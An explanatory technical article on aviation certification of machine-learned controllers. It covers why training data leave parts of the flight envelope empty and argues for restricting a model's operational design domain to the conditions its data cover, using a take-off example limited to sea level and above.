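# Restricting a learned controller to the conditions its training data cover

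## How a learned component is assigned the conditions it may operate in

An automatic flight controller takes in quantities such as speed, height and attitude and computes a command to a control surface or an engine. Engineers normally derive that computation from the physics of the aircraft and write it as program code. In a learned controller, a training procedure instead fits the computation to examples, which may come from recorded flights or a simulator. The same technique produces components that do not control the aircraft, such as one that detects people on a landing pad, and these share a difficulty with learned controllers.

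A learned component's training examples come from particular flights, at some heights and in some weather, but an aircraft in service meets a wider range of conditions. Developers therefore have to state the conditions in which the component may operate and show that their data support this. When the data are insufficient, one remedy is to restrict the component to fewer conditions than the aircraft must handle. Aviation engineers already divided up operating conditions in this way before machine learning, and the remedy builds on their practice.

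### Data in place of a specification

Conventional airborne software leaves a paper trail. Under DO-178C, the standard that guides its certification, a developer must be able to follow each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, then to the tests of that code and their results. The trail must also show that the program contains no code without a requirement behind it. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, explain why a learned model breaks the trail. Such a model is a function f(x; θ) that turns an input x into an output, and θ stands for its adjustable numbers, often millions of them. In supervised learning, where the developer has N example inputs x₁ … x_N with the correct outputs y₁ … y_N, training searches for values of θ that make the average error small:

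(1/N) · Σ cost( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

No single number in θ corresponds to a requirement, as a constant in a hand-written yaw controller would. Durand and colleagues argue that to trace one of these numbers to a requirement, a developer would have to map the training data to that requirement. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) identifies the same gap in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which states that the designer of a learned component cannot derive its lowest-level requirements from the level above, because the trained network is itself that lowest level. The training data thus serve as part of the specification. A written requirement may still call for the runway to appear in the output whenever it is in view, but the examples determine what the right output is at a given height and in a given light.

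The sum in the formula has terms only for the training examples, so training does not directly constrain f at conditions far from all of them. The function still returns a value at those conditions, and nothing in the form of that value distinguishes it from one that the data support.

### Who has to accept the component

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and their systems in Europe, and the FAA does so in the United States. Neither agency prescribes exact engineering practices. According to Durand and colleagues, the agencies recognise acceptable ways of complying with the rules, many of which come from professional associations whose standards have no legal force of their own. For machine learning, the associations SAE International and EUROCAE have a joint committee (G-34 at SAE, WG-114 at EUROCAE). It dates from 2019 and draws its members from industry,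 the authorities and universities, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the development standard that the committee has been drafting. In the meantime, EASA has set out detailed objectives in a concept paper, which is guidance and not yet law, while the FAA sets requirements project by project and plans to use the industry standards as they are completed.

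### Frozen models and models that keep learning

Assigning operating conditions to a learned component is manageable only if its training stops at some point. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper calls learning offline when the developer freezes the model at the end of development, and online when the parameters keep changing in service. The FAA prefers the terms "learned" and "learning" AI, partly because "off-line" might suggest a system without an Internet connection. Both agencies build their present approach around frozen models, because a model that changes in flight is no longer the one that was verified. Durand and colleagues exclude online learning from their method for the same reason. The FAA regards online learning as a research topic that may need new regulations, perhaps including repeated certification.

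A developer can improve a frozen model by recording data in service, training again and releasing an update, but under the FAA's approach each new version has to go through safety assurance before it flies. A statement of permitted conditions therefore applies to only one version, and better data can justify wider conditions for the next.

A model trained by reinforcement learning can be frozen like any other. In this method, the training procedure lets the model act in an environment, usually a simulated one, and adjusts it according to a score for the results. Reinforcement learning is an obvious way to train a controller, but Issue 02 of the concept paper did not cover it. EASA (2026) added it in Proposed Issue 03, which it released for comment.

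### From the flight envelope down to the model

The most familiar statement of permitted conditions in aviation is the flight envelope, the set of combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft may fly. Engineers often give the speed as a Mach number, the ratio of true airspeed to the local speed of sound. On a chart of altitude against Mach number, the envelope is a closed region with sloping edges because the permitted speeds depend on altitude.

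*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) uses the envelope to explain a more general idea, the operational domain (OD), which is the full set of foreseeable conditions in which the complete system must work. The OD includes the envelope and the weather, and may also include take-off weights, routes and airports. EASA's definition amounts to the same thing, and its concept paper makes clear that foreseeable conditions include abnormal and emergency ones.

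Engineers do not build a system in one piece. They divide it into layers and hand requirements down from each layer to the next, and the operational domain goes down with the requirements. The part of it that a given layer receives is that layer's operational design domain, or ODD. The layers of a system that uses machine learning, in EASA's breakdown with the model shown separately, are these:

| Layer | What it contains | Conditions assigned to it |
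|---|---|---|
| System | Conventional subsystems and at least one that uses machine learning | Operational domain (OD) |
| Subsystem | At least one machine-learning constituent | The subsystem's ODD |
| Machine-learning constituent | One or more learned models, with the conventional processing before and after them | Constituent domain |
| Model | The fitted function itself | Model domain |

The constituent, a layer that conventional practice lacks, is a bundle of hardware and software that engineers integrate as a unit. Ordinary code cleans the incoming data and puts them on a common scale before they reach the model, then converts the model's output back into usable units or combines the outputs of several models. EASA defines an ODD for the constituent but not for any lower layer. Kaakai and colleagues add a domain for the model, which they call the MLMODD, and call the constituent's domain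 the MLCODD.

This extra step matters when the data don't cover the whole constituent domain, C. The model domain, M, lies inside C, and the model handles inputs in M. Inputs in C but outside M are outliers for the model, though ordinary for the constituent. Kaakai and colleagues require that the model never receive these inputs and that the constituent still handle them, for instance by filtering them out before the model or by switching to another function. The subsystem must handle inputs outside C. A smaller model domain therefore moves some conditions from the learned part to conventional parts, without reducing the number the aircraft must handle. In the paper's example, a take-off function, the model domain stops at sea level because data from lower airports were lacking, while the constituent domain continues below it.

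Kaakai and colleagues proposed a vocabulary as part of the joint committee's work and intended it for the committee's standard. Their paper tests the vocabulary on an illustrative envelope, and they acknowledge that its validation rests largely on agreement within the committee. Such agreement is a reasonable basis for definitions, but it is not evidence that a component developed with them is safe.

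### What goes into the description of a domain

To write a domain down, engineers list parameters and give each a range of admissible values. Where it matters they also give a distribution, meaning how often each value occurs. Kaakai and colleagues sort the parameters by where they arise:

- Environmental parameters lie outside the aircraft system. Air temperature is one; for a component that relies on a camera, brightness is another.
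- Operational parameters belong to the aircraft's own state, such as its altitude or its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.
- System health parameters record what may be broken. A domain may cover only an aircraft in working order, or it may include flight with a failed actuator, the device that moves a control surface.

Taken separately, the ranges describe a box with one dimension per parameter. The real domain is usually a smaller region within that box, because the parameters depend on one another, as speed and altitude do in the flight envelope. EASA allows for this by letting the range of one parameter vary with the value of another.

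Operating conditions also need more detailed descriptions for a constituent than for the whole system. For the system, it may be enough to say that the aircraft flies in haze. For a constituent that works from camera images, the description must include how haze affects contrast. It must also include the blur that vibration causes at the camera, which nobody would list for the aircraft as a whole. A constituent domain may therefore have narrower ranges than the operational domain and still have more parameters.

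EASA expects developers to refine the description of the operating conditions over several rounds, and suggests that they might stop when the model or the constituent meets its performance requirements. Measured performance then helps set the boundary of those conditions, along with higher-level requirements. EASA gives little guidance on how to do this work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), cites this lack of guidance as the reason for its tabular notation for domains.

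### A domain equal to the system's, larger or smaller

A designer does not have to give the learned component exactly the same operational domain as the system. In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues consider matching domains ideal, because the component can then be used in every operation of the aircraft and nobody has to track when it may be used.

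Kaakai and colleagues allow a model's domain to be larger than the operational domain of the whole system, for the sake of robustness. EASA permits this as an exception, for one or a few parameters, where it improves the model's performance. Suppose an aircraft may fly in air as cold as −40 °C. A model trained only down to that temperature has examples on just one side of the limit, while training down to −50 °C gives it examples on both sides. Kaakai and colleagues don't describe a model's domain as larger than that of the constituent around it, only as the same or, often in practice, smaller.

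Giving a component a smaller domain than the system that contains it limits the design to what is feasible. EASA gives the example of a constituent with stricter weather limits than its system, so that the model works only where its performance meets the requirements. Torens and colleagues mention operation by day but not by night, and count the reduced training and validation as a benefit. They also note that the component can then be used only in part of the operation, and that someone must notice when the aircraft leaves that part. Assigning this task to the pilot would add to an existing workload, so they favour an automatic check.

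In one flight test, a drone standing in for an air taxi approached a landing spot while a learned detector searched the camera image for people. The detector's domain covered altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of 0 to 10 metres per second, and pitch and roll each within 10 degrees of level. The team had recorded the training images under those conditions. People would look too small in the image from higher up and too large from lower down. Greater speed could degrade the picture, and tilting the drone changes the perspective. The team noted that the description should also include time of day or image brightness, but left them out of this study, so a night flight could fall within all four ranges.

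The developers of a detector of other aircraft chose its operating ranges first, including 10,000 to 15,000 feet and 300 to 430 miles per hour, and then used a flight simulator to render training images within those ranges. Developers who depend on recorded flights may instead have to base the ranges on the data they have, because they can't generate more at will.

### What learning assurance asks for

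Development assurance, aviation's established method for finding and correcting design errors, works from written requirements. EASA keeps it for the upper layers of a system and adds learning assurance for the layers below. Learning assurance consists of planned activities that give adequate confidence that a model learned from data meets its requirements and generalises, meaning that it performs well on inputs not used in development. Developers divide their data into three independent sets for this purpose. They fit the model to the training set, tune settings such as the number of layers in a network on the validation set, and keep the test set for a final assessment.

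That assessment has a built-in limit. EASA's definition of generalisation refers to unseen data from the same distribution as the training data, so a good test score supports a claim about conditions like those in the data but gives little support to any wider claim. EASA separately asks for robustness under adverse conditions, including rare ones, but much still depends on how the data relate to the domain. EASA says the data should be complete, meaning that they cover every required part of the domain to a degree the developer sets in advance, and representative, meaning that conditions occur in the data in about the same proportions as in operation.

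Data can be representative without being complete, or the reverse. Suppose that one landing in a thousand takes place in a severe crosswind, and that a developer picks 500 landings at random. The sample may be representative, but the chance that it contains no severe crosswind is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. A developer who instead collects fifty landings in every band of wind speed covers the whole range of winds but greatly overrepresents severe crosswinds. Representativeness helps to predict average performance, while completeness affects whether the model has any examples of rare conditions to learn from. EASA measures completeness against the operational design domain, so the same recordings can be incomplete for one domain and complete for a smaller one inside it.

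## Why training data leave parts of the operating envelope empty

An airline that records all its flights for a year collects mostly data from cruise in ordinary weather, and a second year mostly adds more of the same. Some operating conditions have little data because aircraft pass through them quickly. Others have none because the recorded aircraft never encounter them, because flying in them would be dangerous, or because the instruments work badly in them. The cause matters to a developer because longer recording can help only with conditions the aircraft encounter.

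### Four causes of missing data

When a recorder takes one sample every second, a regime's share of the data equals its share of flying time. In reinforcement learning, the data are the situations that come up in simulated episodes, so the shares depend on how the developer sets up those episodes. In *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Marquis and Farhood (2026) trained controllers for a small fixed-wing drone in simulation and made its control surfaces stick at random. The drone has two ailerons, which are on the wings and roll it, but only one rudder, which is on the tail and turns its nose left or right. Aileron failures therefore came up twice as often as rudder failures. The simplest of the trained networks coped much worse with a faulty rudder than with a faulty aileron, and Marquis and Farhood suggest that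 the imbalance contributed. Their comparison doesn't rule out that an aircraft with a faulty rudder is simply harder to fly.

Other conditions are missing from the data because they are dangerous. Nobody repeatedly flies an aircraft to the edge of losing control just to collect examples, and accidents are too rare to fill the gap. ASSURE's *Best Engineering Practices for Automated Systems* (2025), which a group of universities wrote for the FAA, describes data on drone hazards and accidents as scarce and recommends a risk assessment method that needs little data. Simulated crashes are harmless, but simulation doesn't remove every limit. Marquis and Farhood let a control surface stick at no more than half of its full travel, because beyond that the drone may not have enough control left to follow its path in wind. The training data therefore contained no examples of the worst failures, and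 for some of them there may be no correct command to learn.

The choice of aircraft, routes and months can exclude a condition from the data altogether. The take-off function's model domain stops at sea level because the routes provided no data from lower airports. A trial that runs from May to September excludes most icing. The aircraft itself can also fall outside the data. Vaidya and Keshavan (2025), in *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller on simulated quadrotors, drones with four rotors, whose maximum thrust was between 2 and 2.75 times their weight, then flew a real drone with a ratio of 1.9. Developers can at least look up where gaps of this kind begin, because they know which airports and aircraft the recordings came from.

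Poor sensors produce a gap that is harder to notice, because the recordings exist but are wrong. ASSURE puts the usual error of satellite positioning at 1 to 10 metres and reports that accuracy gets much worse between tall buildings. The ground noticeably changes a small drone's thrust only within a layer of air much thinner than this error. A landing recorded with satellite height alone may therefore link the drone's behaviour to the wrong height.

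Simulators also represent some conditions poorly. Wind around buildings depends on their height and spacing, and ASSURE notes that standard meteorological tools fail to capture it, so its researchers had to build separate airflow models of parts of New York, Chicago, Los Angeles and Dallas. Marquis and Farhood, like many others, used the Dryden model, which reproduces the statistics of turbulence but does not include buildings. That is reasonable for open country, but the training data it produces do not cover the swirling air behind a particular tower.

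### Close to the ground

An airliner approaching a runway at 72 metres per second (140 knots) on the usual slope of about 3 degrees descends at about 3.8 metres per second. It passes through the last 35 metres, roughly the wingspan of a single-aisle jet, in nine seconds. Levelling off before touchdown and the first moments after take-off add a few more seconds. On a two-hour flight, these seconds supply only 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of the samples, so training that minimises average error gives them little weight.

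A set of 100,000 flights includes about 100,000 landings, so low altitude on its own is thinly sampled but not empty. A developer can correct the proportion by drawing more samples from it. But the aircraft behaves differently at low altitude, and how it differs depends on other conditions, which may be rare.

Ground effect accounts for part of the difference. A wing produces lift by pushing air downwards. Nearby ground restricts that flow, so the wing produces more lift and less drag at the same angle of attack. The air at the tail also moves downwards less, which tends to push the nose down. The same command to the elevator, the tail surface that raises and lowers the nose, therefore has a different result at 5 metres than at 500.

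For rotors there is a simple formula, which Cheeseman and Bennett published in 1955. With r for the rotor's radius and h for its height, the thrust near the ground compares with the thrust far from it as follows:

thrust near ground / thrust in free air = 1 / (1 − (r / 4h)²)

*To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) applies this relation to a simulated palm-sized quadrotor. The extra lift is 0.65 per cent of the drone's weight at a height of 7 centimetres and 8.6 per cent at 2 centimetres, so data from 7 centimetres would show less than a tenth of the effect at 2. The formula holds only down to a height of about half a rotor radius, and below that the computed thrust grows without limit. The simulation avoids this by using a height of 1.2 centimetres in the formula whenever the drone is lower. A controller that learned to land in this simulator would have learned the last centimetre of the descent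 from lift computed at that substitute height.

Measurements on a real quadrotor show that thrust is only part of the problem. *Ground-Effect-Aware Modeling and Control for Multicopters* (2025) measured how far a drone's tilt departed from the commanded tilt as it hovered at lower and lower heights. Without any correction, the error was largest at 20 centimetres. The paper also compared several corrections in flight at 1 metre per second, 12 centimetres above the ground. Neural Lander, a neural network that predicts the additional force near the ground, reduced the vertical error from 8.6 to 4.9 centimetres, but the horizontal error rose slightly, from 6.5 to 6.8 centimetres. The paper's own method, which also corrects the twisting forces, reduced the vertical error to 1.0 centimetres and the horizontal error to 4.4. A data set that recorded height and thrust but not those twisting forces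 would have seemed complete but lacked data the controller needed.

Wind shear, a change of wind over a short distance, adds to this. Lift grows with the square of airspeed, the aircraft's speed through the air. If an airliner approaching at an airspeed of 72 metres per second descends from a headwind of 10 metres per second into one of 2, its momentum keeps its ground speed nearly constant for a moment. Its airspeed therefore drops to 64 metres per second, and its lift falls to (64/72)², or 79 per cent, of its earlier value. The same change leaves a drone flying at 21 metres per second with only 38 per cent of its lift. An aircraft can recover by descending a little at cruising height, but not at 30 metres.

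The airflow models in ASSURE's report show vortices at the corners of tall buildings and fast, shifting wind along the streets between them. In simulations of these winds, drones rolled, yawed and strayed from their paths. ASSURE therefore advises operators to avoid sharp turns near building corners and to look for calmer periods before they fly. A fleet that follows this sensible advice will collect little data on the winds that are hardest for a controller to handle.

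### Airfields below sea level

Few airfields lie below sea level. The lowest, Bar Yehuda, beside the Dead Sea in Israel, is about 378 metres below. Furnace Creek in Death Valley, California, is about 64 metres below. Amsterdam's Schiphol, one of the busiest airports in Europe, is only about 3 metres below.

A simple count of take-offs below sea level can therefore mislead. An airline based at Schiphol has many thousands, but almost none of its data are informative about a runway 378 metres below sea level. The count also depends on how the developer defines altitude. Aircraft instruments often use pressure altitude, which is the height at which the measured air pressure would occur in a standard atmosphere. On a high-pressure day, at 1,030 hectopascals, a runway at sea level has a pressure altitude of about −140 metres. Flights from ordinary coastal airports may therefore give a model plenty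 of examples below zero if its input is pressure altitude, but none if its input is height above sea level.

In standard conditions, air at Bar Yehuda airfield is about 4 per cent denser than air at sea level, so an aircraft handles much as it does elsewhere. An engineer who knows the physics would expect a conventional controller to work there. There is less reason to expect this of a learned controller, because its output need not change as smoothly as air density does.

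### Rare conditions and rare combinations

Temperature affects air density more than those few hundred metres do. At equal pressure, density varies inversely with absolute temperature, so air at −40 °C is about 36 per cent denser than air at 45 °C. At the same true airspeed, the colder air increases both a wing's lift and a control surface's turning effect by about 36 per cent. An operator with routes in one climate records data from only part of this temperature range.

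Icing is rare in flight records partly because crews avoid it where they can. Ice changes a wing's shape, which lowers its maximum lift and raises its drag. When crews do meet icing, they leave it and use heating or other equipment to remove the ice. Recorded encounters are therefore mostly short and mild, but a controller may need to handle severe ones.

Component failures are rare and varied. A control surface may stick at different positions, respond slowly, or move without a command. Each failure changes the aircraft's response differently, and examples of one may not help the controller handle another. The experiments described below include a case where they did not.

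A combination of conditions can be rare even if each condition is common. A wet runway, a strong crosswind, darkness and a heavy load might each occur on one take-off in ten. If they were independent, all four would occur together on one take-off in 10,000. Rain and strong wind often arrive together, so the true figure may be higher, but there are still too many combinations for the data to cover. Six parameters with five bands each give 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. If 100,000 flights were spread evenly, each combination would have about six, but real flights are concentrated in a small number of combinations. There is also no simple way to measure how much of the space the data cover. In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues found no method that measured completeness or representativeness directly.

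### What ten take-offs can show

In an illustrative example, a developer tests a finished model on 100,000 recorded take-offs that played no part in its training, and sees no failures. Only ten of those take-offs are from runways below sea level.

If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves this chance at 5 per cent or more is an upper bound with 95 per cent confidence:

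p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| | All take-offs | Take-offs below sea level |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 100,000 | 10 |
| Failures | 0 | 0 |
| Upper bound on the failure rate, 95% confidence | about 0.003% | about 26% |

The model could therefore have the same perfect record and still fail on a quarter of its take-offs below sea level. To bring the upper bound on that failure rate down to 1 per cent, the developer would need 299 such take-offs without a failure, which means almost three million recordings at the same mix of airports. Bringing it down to 0.003 per cent would take a billion recordings.

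In practice, the developer needs some of the ten take-offs for training. If only two remain for the test, the bound rises to about 78 per cent. Ten take-offs by one aircraft from one airfield in one week are also not independent trials, because they share a runway and much the same weather.

The average score barely changes even when the model does badly on the ten take-offs. If the error is 1 unit on each ordinary take-off and 50 units on each of the ten, the average over all 100,000 is 1.0049, about half a per cent higher than if the ten were ordinary. If the model failed outright on all ten, its success rate would still be 99.99 per cent. These figures are correct for the recorded fleet, but they become wrong when the operator opens a base at a low-lying airfield, because most of one aircraft's take-offs then come from conditions that had almost no weight in the score.

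### Why a low training error does not reach past the data

With ten examples, the developer can at least see some errors. With none, the average error has no terms for the region, and a small example shows how far the model's output there can then vary. Let f(h) be the nose-up command that a trained model gives at height h above sea level, and build another model from it:

g(h) = f(h) + c · max(0, −h)

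The added term is zero at every height above sea level and grows steadily below it. If all the training data come from above sea level, f and g have the same training error for any value of c. If c is 0.1 degrees per metre, their commands differ by 6.4 degrees at Furnace Creek, which is 64 metres below sea level.

Many neural networks consist of large numbers of terms shaped like max(0, −h), so this function is not contrived. Training adjusts each number in the network according to how changing it affects the average error. Changing c doesn't affect the error on these data, so c keeps its starting value, which is usually random. Some developers add a penalty on large numbers, which pulls c towards zero whether or not that suits the aircraft. In a real network, the numbers that determine the output below sea level usually also affect the output above it, so the data constrain them indirectly.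 However, the training error doesn't show how tightly this constrains the output below sea level. To draw firm conclusions about that region, a developer needs tests there or an assumption from outside the data, such as a limit on how fast the correct command can change with height.

### Learned controllers outside their training conditions

The argument does not establish how often learned controllers go wrong outside their training data, and some results are encouraging. Gavra and van Kampen (2024), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, combined reinforcement learning with a search that breeds and selects whole controllers. In simulation, the resulting controller followed commanded attitudes better than a standard learned controller in nine out of ten cases, and they describe it as robust to faults and changed flight conditions. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 had more mixed results.

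Marquis and Farhood ran the most direct test. During training, an aileron or the rudder stuck at one of five positions, from half of its travel in one direction to half in the other, and the controller received the position as an input. In the tests, surfaces also stuck at positions between those five, and all the controllers stayed stable. Marquis and Farhood then tested a failure that training had not included, which they call flutter, where the surface jumped about within a band around some position for 1 to 10 seconds. They ran 1,000 simulated flights for each set of conditions.

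The experiment compared a plain network with networks in which a smaller network takes the fault as input and adjusts the main one. One adjustment method, FiLM, scales and shifts signals inside the main network. Another, LoRA, adds a correction to the main network's weights, and a number called the rank limits how complex that correction can be. The table shows the largest distance from the path in each flight, averaged over the flights with a faulty rudder.

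| Controller | Stuck rudder, as in training | Rudder flutter, not in training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 11.6 m | 79.4 m |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 14.0 m | 21.7 m |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 9.7 m | 20.1 m |
| FiLM, best version | 9.6 m | 18.7 m |

The plain network did better than the rank-32 LoRA network with a stuck rudder, but its error was more than three times the LoRA network's with a fluttering rudder. A developer who chose between the two by their scores on familiar failures would have picked the wrong one. In its worst flights, the plain network strayed 36.8 metres from the path with a stuck rudder and 159.9 metres with flutter. For the best FiLM network, those distances were 21.3 and 26.7 metres.

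The plain network did far better with aileron flutter, where its worst error was 34.3 metres, so the unfamiliar kind of failure alone doesn't explain the collapse. The better networks weren't reliable either, as a LoRA network of rank 48 strayed more than 150 metres in flutter even though a lower and a higher rank both did well. All the controllers also received correct information about the fault as it happened, which a real aircraft would have to get from sensors on its control surfaces.

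In another simulation, a learned controller did worse than a conventional one in some unfamiliar conditions and better in others. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry*, Fabisch, Laux and colleagues (2026) trained controllers to hold a spacecraft at the right angles as it descends from 93 to 10 kilometres. The conventional controller they used for comparison adjusts its settings to Mach number and air pressure. In training, the spacecraft always had the same starting attitude, mass and fast-acting flaps, and under those conditions the best learned controller outperformed the conventional one.

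Fabisch and colleagues then changed one condition at a time. When they altered the starting attitude by up to 10 degrees, the learned controller was considerably less stable than the conventional one. They concluded that they could not guarantee stability without testing it, even for small changes. The learned controller was also less stable when they changed how the spacecraft's mass was distributed. But when they slowed the flaps to less than half their normal speed, the conventional controller's performance fell sharply and the learned one held up better, although its training had not deliberately included slow flaps. They suspect that randomly varying the commands during training had a similar effect to a sluggish flap, in which case training had covered the condition by accident. When they later varied these conditions in training, three learned controllers completed between 98 and 100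 per cent of the test descents, against 79 per cent for the conventional controller.

A conventional design thus does not guarantee good behaviour everywhere. *FALCON-S* (2026), a simulator for fixed-wing aircraft that includes ground effect, gave no consistent ranking of controllers either. A conventional linear controller held a state most precisely, but on one airframe it reached the commanded state in only half of the episodes. A controller trained by reinforcement learning was the most consistent.

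Results for quadrotors near the ground are mixed. In *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone with an ordinary controller, then added Neural Lander, a learned correction whose network they had trained on 40,000 data points. The average error fell from 2.20 to 0.57 metres on landing but rose from 0.13 to 0.24 metres on take-off. They describe the correction as specific to its task and say it needs new data when conditions change. However, they were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to make Neural Lander perform well.

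In real flights, Vaidya and Keshavan's controller held up outside its training range. Their 39-gram drone, whose thrust-to-weight ratio was below that range, followed a figure-of-eight at up to 0.75 metres per second. Its average error was 3.5 centimetres at heights of 20 centimetres or more, and 1.9 centimetres at a height of 8 centimetres, where ground effect is much stronger. In simulation, the controller also coped with wind of 10 metres per second, five times the maximum in training.

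The controller's design helps to explain this. It uses the last 50 time steps of the drone's motion and commands to estimate how the drone is responding, then adjusts. An extra push from the ground or the wind affects that estimate even if training never included its cause. The conditions were also favourable, since the thrust-to-weight ratio was only just outside the range and laboratory cameras supplied accurate positions. A drone that lands between buildings has to make the same estimate from satellite positions that may be wrong by several metres.

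## The case for restricting the model to the region its data cover

Vaidya and Keshavan, like Marquis and Farhood, found out how their controllers behaved outside the training conditions by testing them there. The developer with ten recorded take-offs from below sea level has too few to learn much from such a test. Restricting the model makes it less urgent to know how the model behaves outside those conditions, because the developer claims only that it works in the conditions the data cover and leaves the rest to another part of the system, usually a conventional function.

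### A narrower claim from the same recordings

The ten take-offs from runways below sea level are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26 per cent, and a developer who wants to use the model at every runway has to defend that figure to any operator based at such an airfield. The developer can instead match the claim to the evidence by limiting it to runways at sea level or above. This does not improve the model, but it excludes the ten take-offs, and the other 99,990 give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.003 per cent.

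If the model is restricted to the conditions its data cover, something else must handle low runways such as Bar Yehuda. An engineer who designs a conventional take-off function starts from the physics of flight and can calculate how the 4 per cent denser air at Bar Yehuda affects lift and thrust. That calculation is a reason to trust the function there even without recordings from the site. There is no such reason to trust a learned model unless its developer builds a physical constraint into it.

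Mistakes in setting the limit also differ in how much harm they can do. A limit that is too tight keeps the model from acting in some conditions where it would have worked, which a later version can correct. If the limit is too loose, the model acts where nobody has grounds to expect a good result, and an aircraft that has just taken off has little height to recover. A developer who is unsure therefore has reason to prefer the tighter limit, provided that the conventional function is sound.

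The argument assumes that the developer knows which conditions the data cover. The restriction also leaves gaps inside the permitted region, since a limit on altitude does not rule out a wet runway with a strong crosswind at night. Kaakai and colleagues expect that a model may perform poorly in small areas of its domain, and they list separate safeguards for this, such as checking that its outputs stay within a permitted range.

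### Confining the take-off model to sea level and above

Kaakai and colleagues work the idea through for a function that operates during take-off. Its requirements give the machine-learning constituent these ranges:

0 ≤ Mach ≤ 0.4

−1,300 ft ≤ altitude ≤ 15,000 ft

At sea level, Mach 0.4 is about 265 knots, well above the speed at which an airliner leaves the ground, so the function also covers part of the climb. The lower altitude limit is just below Bar Yehuda, which is at −1,240 ft. The example is notional. Kaakai and colleagues simply suppose that there are too few take-off data below sea level for machine learning, and they respond by raising the model's lower limit:

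0 ≤ Mach ≤ 0.4

0 ft ≤ altitude ≤ 15,000 ft

This leaves a strip, −1,300 ft ≤ altitude < 0 ft, that belongs to the constituent but not to the model. The paper misprints this inequality as −1,300 ft ≥ altitude > 0 ft, which no altitude can satisfy, but the surrounding text makes the intended range clear.

Kaakai and colleagues then classify individual points. A nominal point lies in the interior of a domain. An edge case lies on the boundary, with exactly one parameter at its highest or lowest permitted value. A corner case has two or more parameters at such extremes. The paper's formal definition requires only one, which would make every edge case a corner case, but its examples all have two. A corner case is feasible if the combination belongs to the domain. Otherwise it is infeasible and is a type of outlier, a point outside the domain.

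| Point | For the model | For the constituent |
|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.1, 0 ft | Edge case | Nominal |
| Mach 0.4, 0 ft | Corner case | Edge case |
| Mach 0.4, −1,300 ft | Outlier | Feasible corner case |
| Mach 0, 15,000 ft | Infeasible corner case | Infeasible corner case |

An aircraft at Mach 0.1 and 0 ft is accelerating along a runway at sea level. These conditions are ordinary for the constituent, whose domain extends well below them, but they are at the very bottom of the model's domain. At Mach 0.4 and −1,300 ft, the aircraft is outside the model's domain, but the constituent must still produce the correct output.

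The last row describes an aircraft standing still at 15,000 ft. Each value is allowed on its own, but no runway is that high. The highest civil airport, Daocheng Yading in China, is at 14,472 ft. There are no data for this corner or for the strip below sea level, but only the strip needs them, because aircraft do take off below sea level but will never take off at 15,000 ft.

The strip therefore falls under both of Kaakai and colleagues' requirements for such outliers. One keeps the inputs from the model, and the other requires the constituent to process them. When an aircraft prepares to leave Bar Yehuda, the constituent has to detect that the model is not allowed to act, and then produce a command by other means. The aircraft keeps its envelope and the crew can still take off. If the designers wrote down only the requirement on the model, no component would be responsible for those take-offs.

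These requirements are still a proposal. As of August 2025, the joint standards committee had published only two documents, a statement of concerns and a taxonomy, according to SAE International and EUROCAE.

The limit need not be permanent. Kaakai and colleagues want developers to analyse outliers encountered in service and, where justified, to change the domains. Every take-off from Bar Yehuda under the conventional function produces a recording that the developer can use for the next version, so the gap in the data can be filled without using the model there. Filling it may take many years because so few airfields are that low.

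### When the requirement is wrong

Restriction doesn't solve a problem at the top of the speed range in the same example. Aircraft with a high maximum take-off weight, such as cargo aircraft, can often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If an operator installs the function in one of these aircraft and the aircraft reaches Mach 0.45 at 2,000 ft, the input is an outlier for both the model and the constituent.

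If the developer collected every recording that the requirement called for, checking the data against the specified domain would not reveal the problem. Kaakai and colleagues consider two explanations. The manufacturer may have meant the design only for other aircraft, in which case the limit is correct and the cargo operator should not be using the function. Otherwise, a requirement is missing, and the domain in which the constituent actually operates extends to about Mach 0.5.

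Telling the developer to confine the model to Mach 0.4 would change nothing, because it already is. The constituent has a written requirement to respond to a take-off below sea level, and its designers have provided a way to do so, but no such requirement applies at Mach 0.45. Responsibility for that case formally passes to the subsystem around the constituent, but engineers who did not foresee the faster take-offs may not have provided a response there either.

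The engineers have to correct the requirement before restricting the model becomes useful. Once they raise the constituent's limit to Mach 0.5, the developer can check whether the data cover the added speeds. If they don't, the model can stay limited to Mach 0.4 while another function handles faster take-offs. The correction also changes the classification of some points. For example, Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft is a corner of the original constituent domain but only an edge case in the enlarged one, where the corner is at Mach 0.5.

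### Which altitude the limit refers to

Kaakai and colleagues set the model's limit at 0 ft without specifying whether they mean height above sea level or pressure altitude, which varies with the weather. The standard pressure at sea level is 1,013.25 hectopascals (hPa), or 29.921 inches of mercury in the Society of Flight Test Engineers' *Fixed-Wing Performance Standardization*. For a measured pressure p in hectopascals, the standard atmosphere gives

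pressure altitude = 145,442 ft × [1 − (p / 1,013.25)^0.1903]

At 1,040 hPa, which can occur in a strong winter high, a runway at sea level has a pressure altitude of about −720 ft. The same formula gives these approximate values for the airfields already mentioned:

| Runway | 1,000 hPa at sea level | 1,013.25 hPa | 1,040 hPa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal airport, 0 ft | 360 ft | 0 ft | −720 ft |
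| Furnace Creek, −210 ft | 150 ft | −210 ft | −930 ft |
| Bar Yehuda, −1,240 ft | −870 ft | −1,240 ft | −1,970 ft |

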